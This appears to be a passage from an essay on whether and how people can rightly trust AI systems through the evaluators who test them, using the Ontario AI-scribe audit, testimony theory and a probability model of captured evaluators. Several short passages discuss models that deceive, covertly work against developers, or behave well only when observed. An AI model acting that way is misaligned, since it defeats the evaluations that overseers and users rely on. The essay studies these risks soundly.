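# Trusting AI systems through the people who evaluate them

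## What does it mean to trust an AI system through its evaluators?

Most people who use, buy or are affected by an AI system lack the skill, time or access to judge whether it is safe or reliable, so they rely on what evaluators report. Evaluators are people and organisations that test AI systems or examine the companies behind them. Philosophers call evaluators' reports testimony, a term for any statement offered to others as true. Whether it is reasonable to believe a report depends on what the evaluators know, who pays them and how much of their evidence they publish. People have long asked similar questions about doctors, accountants and inspectors.

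Suppose a hospital buyer is choosing an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. She wants to know whether the notes will be accurate. To check this herself, she would need recordings of real consultations, clinicians with time to compare the drafts against them, and a colleague who knows how such software fails. She has only the vendor's brochure and an evaluator's report. She reads the report, which describes no serious problems, and signs the contract.

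Many hospitals do check the AI they use. According to US government figures for 2024 reported by Healthcare Dive, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had checked its accuracy and 74% had checked it for bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, cites lower figures from a study of 2,425 US hospitals, in which 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% assessed bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did less of this evaluation. How hospitals evaluate AI also varies. When UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and KLAS Research surveyed the leaders of a little over two dozen health systems in 2026, 92% reported evaluating outside AI tools before deployment, but some meant a formal protocol and others a small pilot. Only 44% had a dedicated environment for the work. A hospital that runs a short pilot still relies on others for much of what it believes about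 the product.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The buyer depends on both the scribe and the evaluator, but in different ways. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose daily habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on him without trusting him. Those who trust, Baier wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Most later writers dropped "let down" and made betrayal alone the mark of trust, as *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out. The milder wording is worth keeping for evaluators, because "betrayal" is too strong a word for carelessly skipping a test, even though doing so lets readers down.

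People can go on relying on others after they stop trusting them. In another of Baier's examples, shoppers learn that somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. They may still have to buy food there, and they may count on the new security guards to deter poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them. A buyer could rely on an evaluator in the same way, counting only on its fear of a lawsuit.

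Baier argued that reliance becomes trust when we depend on someone's good will and accept the risk that it has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the objections. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them, and a confidence trickster depends on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley based her account on commitment instead of good will. In her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers. If one day there are none, the eater has no complaint unless the two had planned to share the meal. Dormandy (2020), in her *Introduction* to *Trust in Epistemology*, draws the same distinction between expecting *that* a person will do something and expecting it *of*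 her.

Hawley's account fits evaluators better than Baier's. The evaluator has never met the hospital buyer and may feel nothing towards her. But an evaluator that publishes a report under its own name has committed itself to testing competently and reporting honestly, and readers may expect it to do both. Trust is reliance on someone who is thought to be committed or obliged to come through, and who can let one down. The buyer need only rely on the scribe, as she would on a bridge or a clock. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be a proper object of trust, but the buyer's position is the same either way.) Trusting an AI system through its evaluators means relying on the system because one trusts the evaluators, as the buyer does with the scribe.

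Baier also noticed that trusting someone with a task usually means leaving them some discretion. An evaluator decides which tests to run, how many errors are too many, and what goes into the summary. A buyer who could supervise all of these choices would hardly need the evaluator.

Trust is also distinct from trustworthiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, and a trustworthy person is both competent and willing to do what others trust her to do. An evaluator may be honest but not know how to test a scribe, or may know how but have reasons to keep quiet about what it found. Trust also doesn't always follow trustworthiness, since buyers may ignore a careful evaluator they have never heard of and believe a famous one that has grown careless.

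### From the model to the reader

A buyer's belief about the scribe depends on several steps. Somebody tests the model, the evaluator judges what the results mean, someone publishes a report, and the buyer reads it and draws a conclusion. A fault at any step can leave the buyer with a false belief, even if everyone did the other steps well.

In one real case, Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors from which health-care providers could buy AI scribes. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the agency's records of how it chose them.

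To test the software, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings. The vendors generated their notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The agency did not ask to see the software working. The Auditor General pointed out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times or altered the notes, so the evaluators may have been scoring something other than the product.

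Tests can also mislead when everyone is honest. The medical-records company Epic sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recounts that when outside researchers validated the model, it scored an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who does not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The paper uses the case to show how a model can look successful on one population and do badly on another. Products also change after testing. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, wrote up a meeting where participants noted that the Ontario results applied to tools in use through the summer of 2025. Even a fresh result is hard to get for the most capable general models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported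 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they were trying to track were also becoming harder to measure.

Ontario's evaluators, medical professionals from two health organisations, caught the errors. They found invented content in the notes of nine of the 20 approved systems, including a statement that there were "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed any. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The agency still approved all 20 because its scoring rule gave little weight to accuracy. Accuracy of the notes counted for 20 points out of 530, about 4%, while a domestic presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor needed 371 points overall but had no minimum to reach on accuracy.

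Even a sound judgement can lose much of its detail when it is published. An approved list shows only whether a product passed, so a clinic cannot tell from it which products record the wrong drug. Fuller reports also have gaps. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

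The remaining safeguard is the reader, who may take "approved" to mean "accurate" or overlook the date. When reporters asked the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, about the Ontario findings, he answered that humans are still part of the equation (CP24, 2026). He is partly right, since guidelines told doctors to review the drafts by hand, although the software was not required to make them confirm that they had. But a doctor who takes official approval as a sign that the notes are accurate has less reason to read them closely, so an error at one safeguard can weaken the next.

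The patient is even further removed from the evaluation. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) distinguishes the users of an AI system from its "subjects", who are affected by its outputs without having chosen to be, and its "controllers", such as those who develop, buy or regulate it. In a hospital, the buyer is a controller, the doctor a user and the patient a subject. Only the buyer is likely to have read the evaluators' report, so the doctor and patient depend on how well she read it.

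### Extrinsic trust

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what must be true for confidence gained through evaluation to be well placed. They write about trust in the model itself, which Baier would call reliance, but their analysis still applies. It starts with what they call a contract, a statement of what the user expects the model to do, such as "the note will name the drug that the doctor prescribed". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The same model may keep one contract and break another, so its trustworthiness can only be judged for a specific contract.

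A user can gain such trust in two ways. Intrinsic trust comes from following the model's reasoning and finding that it matches one's idea of good reasoning, much as one might believe a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour under evaluation, much as one might trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses or who graduated from a school known for rigorous examinations. The hospital buyer cannot follow the scribe's inner workings, so she can have only extrinsic trust.

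Trusting an AI system through its evaluators requires, independently, that the model be trustworthy and that the evaluation scheme be trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues require that an AI be able to pass the evaluation only if it is capable of keeping the contract. In practice, the test cases must be correct and resemble those the user will meet later, conditions must not shift much between testing and use, and the score must measure what the contract promises.

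Ontario's scheme fails that standard for any contract about accuracy. The average approved vendor scored 405 points, of which 12 were for accurate notes, and would have passed comfortably with the other 393. Jacovi and colleagues also test whether a person's trust is warranted by asking whether it would change if the model's real trustworthiness changed. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user won over by a polished interface, who would feel just as confident if the predictions behind it got worse. A clinic that relied on the approved list alone to judge a scribe's accuracy was in a similar position, because the average vendor's notes could have become worthless without the vendor losing its place. Some of the listed scribes may serve their buyers well, but the list doesn't ensure it.

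Because the requirements are independent, a good evaluator cannot make up for faults in the model. Careful testing of a bad scribe produces an accurate account of its faults, so the buyer can decline to buy it, or the vendor can repair it and submit it again. Jacovi and colleagues call the buyer's attitude in that case warranted distrust, and they count it as a desirable outcome. When a product announcement names a respected evaluator, readers can easily mistake "examined by" for "approved by".

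Jacovi and colleagues list three sources of extrinsic trust: performance data gathered after deployment, test sets with known answers, and the opinion of an expert who acts as the user's proxy. They note that the expert need not be vulnerable to the model, just as someone who evaluates an AI medical scribe will not be treated on the basis of its notes. They add that what makes an expert trustworthy is a question of trust between people, but they do not pursue it. A buyer who relies on the data or test sets instead is still trusting whoever chose the cases, decided which answers were right and reported the score, unless the buyer can check that work.

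### Who evaluates AI, and what they examine

Developers test their own models and write up the risks, and outsiders check some of that work. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, published a review of one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence. Trustworthiness requires both competence, which comes from expertise, and honesty, which independence is meant to protect. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether models covertly work against their developers and also offers its own product,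 Watcher. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Governments also run institutes that evaluate AI systems, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

These organisations examine different kinds of things, as two pieces of work METR published in November 2026 show. Kinniment and colleagues measured what publicly available models can do. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. That required access to the company's own information, because testing a public model could not settle the question.

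The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluating both the systems themselves and companies' training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices. The argument for evaluating these practices is that some dangers never show in the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that does harm inside the company, long before release. Safety also depends heavily on whether the company monitors every place where the model runs, and on what staff do when they see something worrying.

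An audit in the strict sense is narrower still, because the auditor checks a stated claim or practice against a standard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something close to this for AI, in which developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Much evaluation is more exploratory. The evaluator tries to learn what a model can do, and there may be no pass mark, so a reader who assumes that every evaluation is an audit may believe that a model met a standard when none was set.

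Ontario had both kinds of examination. Medical professionals tested the software by marking its notes. The Auditor General audited the organisations that had commissioned the marking, using their scores, their rules and the evaluators' comments. She found that although the evaluators had already established that 12 of the scribes got the drug wrong, this had almost no effect on which products doctors could buy from the list.

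## Why rest trust on evaluators and not on the model itself?

The hospital buyer might wonder why she needs evaluators. If a scribe has drafted thousands of accurate notes, its record seems a better reason to rely on it than anything people have written about it. Some philosophers would agree, since they hold that a machine can be trustworthy, or at least that a good record justifies believing what it produces. Others think that trust belongs with people. They argue that machines lack motives and cannot answer for what they do, that most of the public cannot judge individual systems, and that a model's assurances about itself are weak evidence.

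### Motives and responsibility

In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI systems themselves, as well as the organisations behind them. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects that an AI system is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. Ryan grants that people can feel confident in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable if it fails. But he argues that it does not qualify for trust under accounts based on good will or commitment, because it feels nothing towards the people who depend on it and nobody can sensibly blame it when it fails.

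On "rational" accounts, trust is a prediction from past behaviour, and motives don't matter. AI systems can meet that standard, but Ryan replies that this is only reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but if they know his reasons, they do not trust him.

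Ryan also has the practical worry that calling AI trustworthy makes it easier for its makers to shift blame onto it, like a carmaker that denies responsibility for a crash by saying the car made its own decision. Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, had argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to bear responsibility for what it does. Ryan answers that companies owe society safe products even when those products behave unexpectedly, and he thinks it would be good if this made companies more cautious.

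Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Today's models do a far wider range of work, and it is harder to settle whether they have anything that amounts to a motive than it was in 2020. His point about responsibility holds up better, since a court can fine a company but not a model. Even so, his argument only shows what it is possible to trust. The buyer could accept all of it, say she relies on the scribe rather than trusts it, and still see no need for an evaluator.

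### What the public can judge

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) gives a better reason to rely on evaluators. It considers a common model of trust, in which a person forms a belief about whether something is trustworthy, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. The paper argues that the public has difficulty at every stage. People lack the expertise to assess an AI system, meet more such systems every year, and often do not notice when they are dealing with one. They cannot weigh risks they do not understand. They usually cannot refuse AI either, because it is already part of the services they use, so their distrust does not push companies to improve as a boycott might.

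People already handle this problem elsewhere by trusting institutions to police their members. A patient in an unfamiliar hospital takes a white coat as the sign of a doctor. She assumes that the profession has rules and that someone can punish doctors who break them. Knowles and Richards argue that public trust in AI also needs agreed signs of a trustworthy system, visible penalties, and regulators who can impose them. People would then "not need to trust individual AIs at all", because expert auditors would have examined the systems for them.

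Knowles and Richards want developers to write documentation that auditors can read. Some researchers compare AI documentation to the nutrition labels on food, but Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could use it that way. They also want something like case law, a record of past decisions about which systems were trustworthy and why. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Knowles says of the public, "It's not their responsibility to keep AI honest." She and Richards argue that explaining a model's workings to the public could even erode trust, because it suggests that people must judge the model for themselves.

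The argument shows that most people have to depend on somebody, but not that their dependence is well placed. Ontario's approved list looked like the kind of official signal that Knowles and Richards want, but it gave almost no information about accuracy. They also insist that auditors need the power to enforce, which most AI evaluators lack. A nonprofit such as METR can publish a criticism but cannot take a model off the market. The argument also applies less to the hospital buyer than to her patients, because she has clinicians and data and can refuse to sign.

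### What a model says about itself

Asking the scribe whether its notes are accurate would not help the buyer decide whether to trust it. An accurate model might say yes, but so might an inaccurate one that sounds confident about everything, or one that was trying to deceive her. Confidence based on that answer would also fail the test that Jacovi and colleagues set for warranted trust, since it would stay the same if the model got worse.

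Some of a model's reports about itself are still useful. If an AI scribe flags that it could not make out part of a recording, the doctor knows which part of the note to check. She learns more from an admission like this than from a reassurance, because a deceptive model would have less reason to admit a problem.

Readers can judge an evaluator's honesty by more than its own word, which a dishonest evaluator would give too. They can look at who pays it, compare its old reports with what happened later, and ask other experts about its methods. Its staff also have reputations and careers to lose.

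A model can also have a track record, which is much better evidence than its assurances, but a good record can mislead. Potter's employer would treat his staff the same way whether he respected them or only feared the law, and they might learn which it was only once the legal threat had gone. Similarly, a model that behaved well only when it appeared to be under observation could build an equally good record.

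### The case for relying on the machine

People who would rest trust on the model itself have answers to much of this. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) argues that accounts like Baier's rely too much on human psychology. On this view, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. An AI system makes no promises, but its functions determine what it ought to do, much as a heart ought to pump blood.

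A product gets functions both from what its designers intend it to do and from its history. Knives still exist because earlier knives cut things well, so a knife ought to cut even if its designer intended something else. Simion and Kelp use this distinction to explain what is wrong with a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise common tumours. The system works as its designers planned, but people keep making cancer-detection systems because they find tumours, and the historical function takes priority when the two conflict. The account also explains why different systems need different qualities. A system that scores creditworthiness should explain its decisions, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may need to explain less to patients, since few could follow the explanation.

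One critic, Song (2023), replied in *Network of AI and trustworthy* that trustworthy AI takes both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it, and objected that if AI could be trustworthy, it could betray us. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, answered that perhaps AI can betray us. They think trust is distinguished by an expectation of how something ought to behave, and that an AI system's functions give us grounds for such an expectation. They add that people already talk of trusting their own well-kept car and distrusting a neighbour's old wreck. Trust also matters in practice, because patients who do not trust a diagnostic system may refuse to rely on it even where it detects cancer better than doctors do.

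Much of that dispute is about a word, and replacing "trust" with "reliance" would change little in Kelp and Simion's account. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise a more serious objection. They point to YouTube's recommender system, which could be excellent at keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, and compare it to a trustworthy gang member who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders. Their reply is consistent, but it shows how little the hospital buyer learns from being told that a product fulfils its function. Scribes might stay on the market because they save doctors time, even if they sometimes name the wrong drug.

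Another argument for trusting the machine itself concerns when people are justified in believing its results. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) makes this argument about computer simulations, many of which involve too many steps for anyone to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes essentially opaque, meaning that human limits prevent anyone from knowing everything in them that bears on whether the result is right. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists do not have to check every step before believing a result. If they did, they could believe hardly any simulation. The paper adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good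 cup likely, which isn't true when a bad machine makes a good cup by luck.

Their version, computational reliabilism, says that a belief about the result of a simulation is justified if the simulation is a reliable process. They list four kinds of evidence for that:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation checks the results against the world.
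- Robustness analysis, which compares models with different structures to see whether they agree. One group of researchers ran two very different simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy side by side.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

None of this requires anyone to see inside the process. Durán later took a similar position on medicine with Karin Jongsma. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), they argued that trust in AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and does not necessarily require transparency.

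Lange asks when people should defer to a system that outperforms them. Suppose a system gets 95 diagnoses in 100 right and a doctor gets 80. She will be right 80 times if she overrules it whenever they disagree and 95 times if she always defers. She can beat 95 only if she can tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes. Some philosophers conclude that she should set her own reasons aside entirely. Lange disagrees, partly because AI systems seldom show the hesitation or faulty reasoning that would reveal a human expert's mistakes, and partly because doctors who always defer may lose the skill to notice errors. He thinks she should treat the system's output as one strong reason among others.

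Lange recommends that users defer by default to a system of demonstrated reliability, except when the question falls outside the domain in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has information that the system plausibly did not consider. For example, a doctor may know that her patient has just returned from a malarial region, which the software may not have taken into account.

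*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, but Lange's advice can hold even if that is true. In a later paper on chatbots in mental healthcare, Lange accepts that trusting the chatbot may be inappropriate but argues that people can rationally give its output weight in proportion to its demonstrated reliability. This is the most persuasive version of the rival view because it doesn't depend on whether machines can be trusted, betrayed or blamed.

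### Who measured the reliability?

On all of these views, the buyer should rely on the scribe if it is reliable, but she still has to find out whether it is.

On Goldman's original theory, her belief can be justified even if she never finds out. Suppose two Ontario clinics with the same evidence each choose a scribe from the approved list, and only one happens to get an accurate product. On this theory, only the doctors at that clinic are justified in believing their notes. That may be a defensible account of justification, but it doesn't help either clinic choose.

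Durán and Formanek amend the theory to address this difficulty. A simulation that needs random numbers will give misleading results if the program generating them is faulty, however carefully the scientists do everything else. So scientists who rely on a method of checking must also have reasons to think that the method works. This produces a chain of reliable processes, each supporting the next. They admit in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends.

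For anyone outside the laboratory, most links in that chain are people, including whoever recorded past uses and decided whether to include the failures. Epic's advertised figures for its sepsis model were one weak link. Lange's exceptions also depend on other people, because a doctor cannot recognise that a question falls outside the validated domain unless someone has told her what the domain is. The companies that measure and advertise AI's accuracy are under plenty of the social and economic pressures that can bias human experts, although Lange notes that part of AI's appeal is its freedom from them.

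Lange himself thinks few current systems meet his conditions, which are sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. He thinks specialised medical imaging systems come closest, when they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. These are also the systems that other people have examined most closely.

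A buyer who relies on the model's record is therefore usually relying on someone's testimony about it. The rival view is still right that an evaluator's opinion matters only for what it reveals about the system. An evaluator can show that a system works without understanding how.

### Outputs that users can check

Users can sometimes measure reliability themselves, and then they need an evaluator much less. The clearest case is a computer-checked proof. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a separate program can check that each step follows from earlier ones, and anyone can rerun the check. The proof is no less valid if the system that wrote it is erratic or even deceptive. Readers still depend on the checking program and must make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they don't need to know anything about the model's record.

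A weather forecast is different, because nobody can check it until the day arrives. But the outcome is soon public, so users can track how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days. If the forecasts are sound, it should rain on about 70 of those days. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about ten if the days are roughly independent. If it rains on only 45, anyone who kept count can see that something is wrong with the forecasts. But the same record is little help in judging how the forecaster would handle a storm that comes once in a century.

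The scribe falls somewhere in between. A doctor who was in the room can spot an invented finding if she reads the draft carefully. She is less likely to notice an omission, because nothing on the page points to it. The patient, who may never have seen the note, can check even less. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) describes the same problem in science. Researchers once designed a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label whatever is in the picture a toaster. A scientist will probably notice if her software calls a seagull a toaster, but she may miss an equally serious error that looks plausible.

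Users' own experience is weakest as evidence about rare catastrophes. If a system does something disastrous once in every 100,000 uses, about 99% of the people who have used it 1,000 times will never have seen it fail. If the failure occurs only in special circumstances, such as when the model has access to a power grid, ordinary users might never see it. Pooling users' records would help with failures that are merely rare, but somebody has to collect the records and recognise the failures in them. And when a single failure would be catastrophic, waiting to learn the failure rate is too dangerous. Evaluators may struggle to find such behaviour too, but they can search for it deliberately, in conditions that users never meet.

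Everyday satisfaction with a model is a poor guide to whether it is safe. People who use a model to write code or summarise documents see many of its mistakes and can fairly judge how well it does that work. But their judgment is not evidence of what the model would do with an opportunity they have never given it.

### Someone to answer for the result

Scientists have long relied on results they could not check. In the 1980s the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that in large research teams, no single member can vouch for the whole result, so each has to trust that the others were competent and honest. Building on his work, Koskinen describes what she calls the necessary trust view, which holds that science depends on trust between people who can answer for their contributions. This view is widely accepted among philosophers who study how scientists produce knowledge together. Peer review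 and careful records limit that trust, but they also depend on the honesty of reviewers and record-keepers.

This picture used to hold for scientific instruments. A biologist may not understand her microscope, but she can trust someone who does to have built it properly. Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement. When an image classifier sorts a scientist's data, even its developers cannot fully follow how it reached its results, so no one can take full and informed responsibility for them. That includes responsibility for value judgments, such as whether to risk more false alarms or more missed cases. In her view, Durán and Formanek describe current practice well but do not address this problem, because they explain how scientists can rely on a process but not who is responsible for it.

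One option is to treat the scientist and the software as a single extended agent, with the human responsible for the whole. The philosophers Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if the human can monitor the process and respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen thinks a scientist using an opaque classifier cannot do this. Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement, since people rely on their own memories without monitoring them. Koskinen replies that scientists don't accept memory so easily when justifying a claim. Historians, for example, do not accept recollections as evidence without question.

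Koskinen responds similarly to John Zerilli and his colleagues, who argued that people demand more transparency from machines than from human decision-makers. A scientist may be unable to describe the processes behind a hunch, but must then support it with reasons that others can examine. An opaque model's output may come with no such reasons. Koskinen does accept Eamon Duede's proposal for a limited use of opaque AI, in which scientists use it to suggest hypotheses and then justify them by other means. As with the computer-checked proof, it does not matter how the model found its answer.

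The most debatable part of Koskinen's argument is its demand for full understanding. People are often responsible for things they only partly understand. A drug company, for example, is responsible for a medicine even if nobody knows exactly how it works. Ryan would hold AI companies responsible on similar grounds, however much their products surprise them. But Koskinen is asking for someone who knows enough beforehand to vouch for a result, which is different from accepting blame after a failure. A company's promise to pay for any harm gives patients some protection, but it doesn't help their doctors decide whether to believe the note.

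An evaluator cannot give Koskinen everything she asks for, because the model is usually as opaque to the evaluator as to anyone else. But the evaluator can answer for its own work, including which cases it tried, what it left out and how it reached its conclusion. If an AI scribe records the wrong drug, the evaluator may not know why, but the hospital can ask whether the evaluator tested for that error and, if so, why its report described no serious problems.

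## How much should an evaluator's report change what we believe?

Readers can ask an evaluator how it reached its conclusion, but most cannot check the answer. The hospital buyer has not heard the test recordings, and even if she had, she might not know a good test from a poor one. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that someone in her position can still rationally believe the result, provided they have good reasons to think that the evaluator has good reasons for it. In practice, she needs reasons to think that the evaluator knows the subject and did the necessary work.

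Hardwig admitted that he might never be able to follow the mathematics behind relativity, but he believed the theory anyway. If beliefs like that were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each could check a smaller share of what was known. He also thought that people who insisted on judging everything themselves would end up with crude and untested opinions. Even scientists could not work that way. One physics paper he cites has 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's point when they ask on what basis people should believe AI agents, which may in turn rely on other AI agents.

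A chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a hundred hospitals buy an AI scribe because of one evaluator's report, their purchases add no evidence that it works. If the evaluator never ran the tests, none of the hospitals has a sound basis for its belief, even if each acted sensibly.

Hardwig thought that laypeople should usually defer to experts, but that they can reasonably refuse if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such objections matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments. The buyer can't test the evaluator's arguments, so she can reasonably ask who paid for the report.

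In a second paper (1991), Hardwig described a trustworthy source as truthful, competent and conscientious. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) recounts that Hardwig did not expect self-interest to produce these qualities, since colleagues catch cheats too rarely and may not deal with each other often enough for a bad reputation to matter. Kappel also finds a gap in Hardwig's first argument. Someone with good reasons to believe that a colleague has good reasons for a claim already knows a lot about that colleague and hardly needs to trust her. Members of large research teams often know much less about each other. Kappel suggests that trust is a disposition to believe a source without reasoning it through each time. Trust can still produce knowledge if the person who trusts can tell good sources from bad ones and reacts to signs of trouble.

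### Does a report need independent support?

Philosophers disagree about how much a listener has to know about a speaker before believing her. Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, think the listener needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, whose view goes back at least to Thomas Reid, think people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists Hardwig as a non-reductionist.

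Each view has trouble with certain everyday cases. Reductionists struggle to explain why a visitor to a new country seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to her hotel, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionists have to explain why it seems gullible to believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing in particular counts against the claim.

The stranger giving directions has nothing to gain by sending the visitor the wrong way, but an evaluator of a commercial product may lose a client if it finds a fault. A non-reductionist can treat that financial interest as a reason to doubt the evaluator's report. The buyer would then need positive reasons to believe it, so the two views have similar practical implications for reports like this.

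Paying an evaluator is a worry when whoever pays would prefer a particular answer. A non-reductionist might reply that nearly all experts work for money, and that nobody doubts a house surveyor for charging a fee. But the person buying the house usually pays the surveyor, and she wants to know about any damp.

Strict reductionism is still too demanding. Almost everything the buyer can learn about an evaluator, such as who funds it and how its past findings held up, comes from what other people say. If she had to check each of those people without relying on anyone else's word, she could hardly believe any report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hybrid views on which the listener needs some reasons, but weaker ones than reductionists require, and the speaker must actually be reliable. For commercial reports, a sensible version would let the buyer rely on testimony about the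 evaluator from people with no stake in the sale.

The buyer may also have more to go on than this debate suggests. *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony* (Faulkner, 2002) rejects the assumption that people mostly lack reasons for accepting testimony, because they have background beliefs about the kind of testimony it is, the situation, the speaker's character and whether the claim is likely to be true. The buyer knows, for instance, that vendors like to quote good reviews and that most scribes make some mistakes.

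All of these views are about whether she is justified in believing the report. They give little help in deciding how much the report should raise her confidence when she only suspects that the evaluator is biased.

### A model with one evaluator

A small probability model can help answer this question. Suppose an AI system is either safe or dangerous, and an evaluator reports either no serious problem (a favourable report) or a serious problem (an adverse report). An honest evaluator catches a dangerous system with probability *d* and wrongly flags a safe one with probability *f*. But the evaluator may be captured, meaning that its findings serve the developer, intentionally or not. In the model, a captured evaluator always reports favourably. The reader cannot tell whether the evaluator is captured, and puts the probability at *c*.

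Let *d* be 0.9 and *f* be 0.1, and suppose the reader starts out 80% sure that the system is safe. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 would be safe and 200 dangerous. If every evaluator were honest, 720 of the safe systems and 20 of the dangerous ones would receive favourable reports. About 97% of those 740 systems would be safe, so a favourable report should leave her about 97% sure.

Now suppose that one evaluator in five is captured. Captured evaluators would see 200 of the systems and pass them all, including 40 dangerous ones. Honest evaluators would see the other 800 and pass 576 safe systems and 16 dangerous ones. Of the 792 favourable reports, 736, or about 93%, would concern safe systems. Most of the dangerous systems that passed would have done so because of capture rather than honest error.

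The general rule is easier to state in odds. The odds of safety are the probability that the system is safe divided by the probability that it is dangerous, so 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, tells the reader to multiply those odds by a factor. For a favourable report, the factor is:

[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)]

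The Bayes factor for a favourable report is the chance of getting one if the system is safe, divided by the chance of getting one if it is dangerous. The report is strong evidence of safety when this factor is much larger than 1. Capture of the evaluator makes favourable reports more likely in both cases, which brings the factor closer to 1, where the report should not change the reader's belief.

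| Probability of capture (*c*) | Factor for a favourable report | Belief in safety, starting from 80% | Highest factor possible (1/*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 97% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 95% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 93% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 87% | 2 |

The percentages in the third column look close together because the reader was fairly confident to begin with. The differences are clearer in the remaining risk. An honest evaluator's favourable report lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous from 20% to under 3%. If the evaluator is as likely as not to be captured, the same report lowers it only to about 13%.

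### Better tests or less capture

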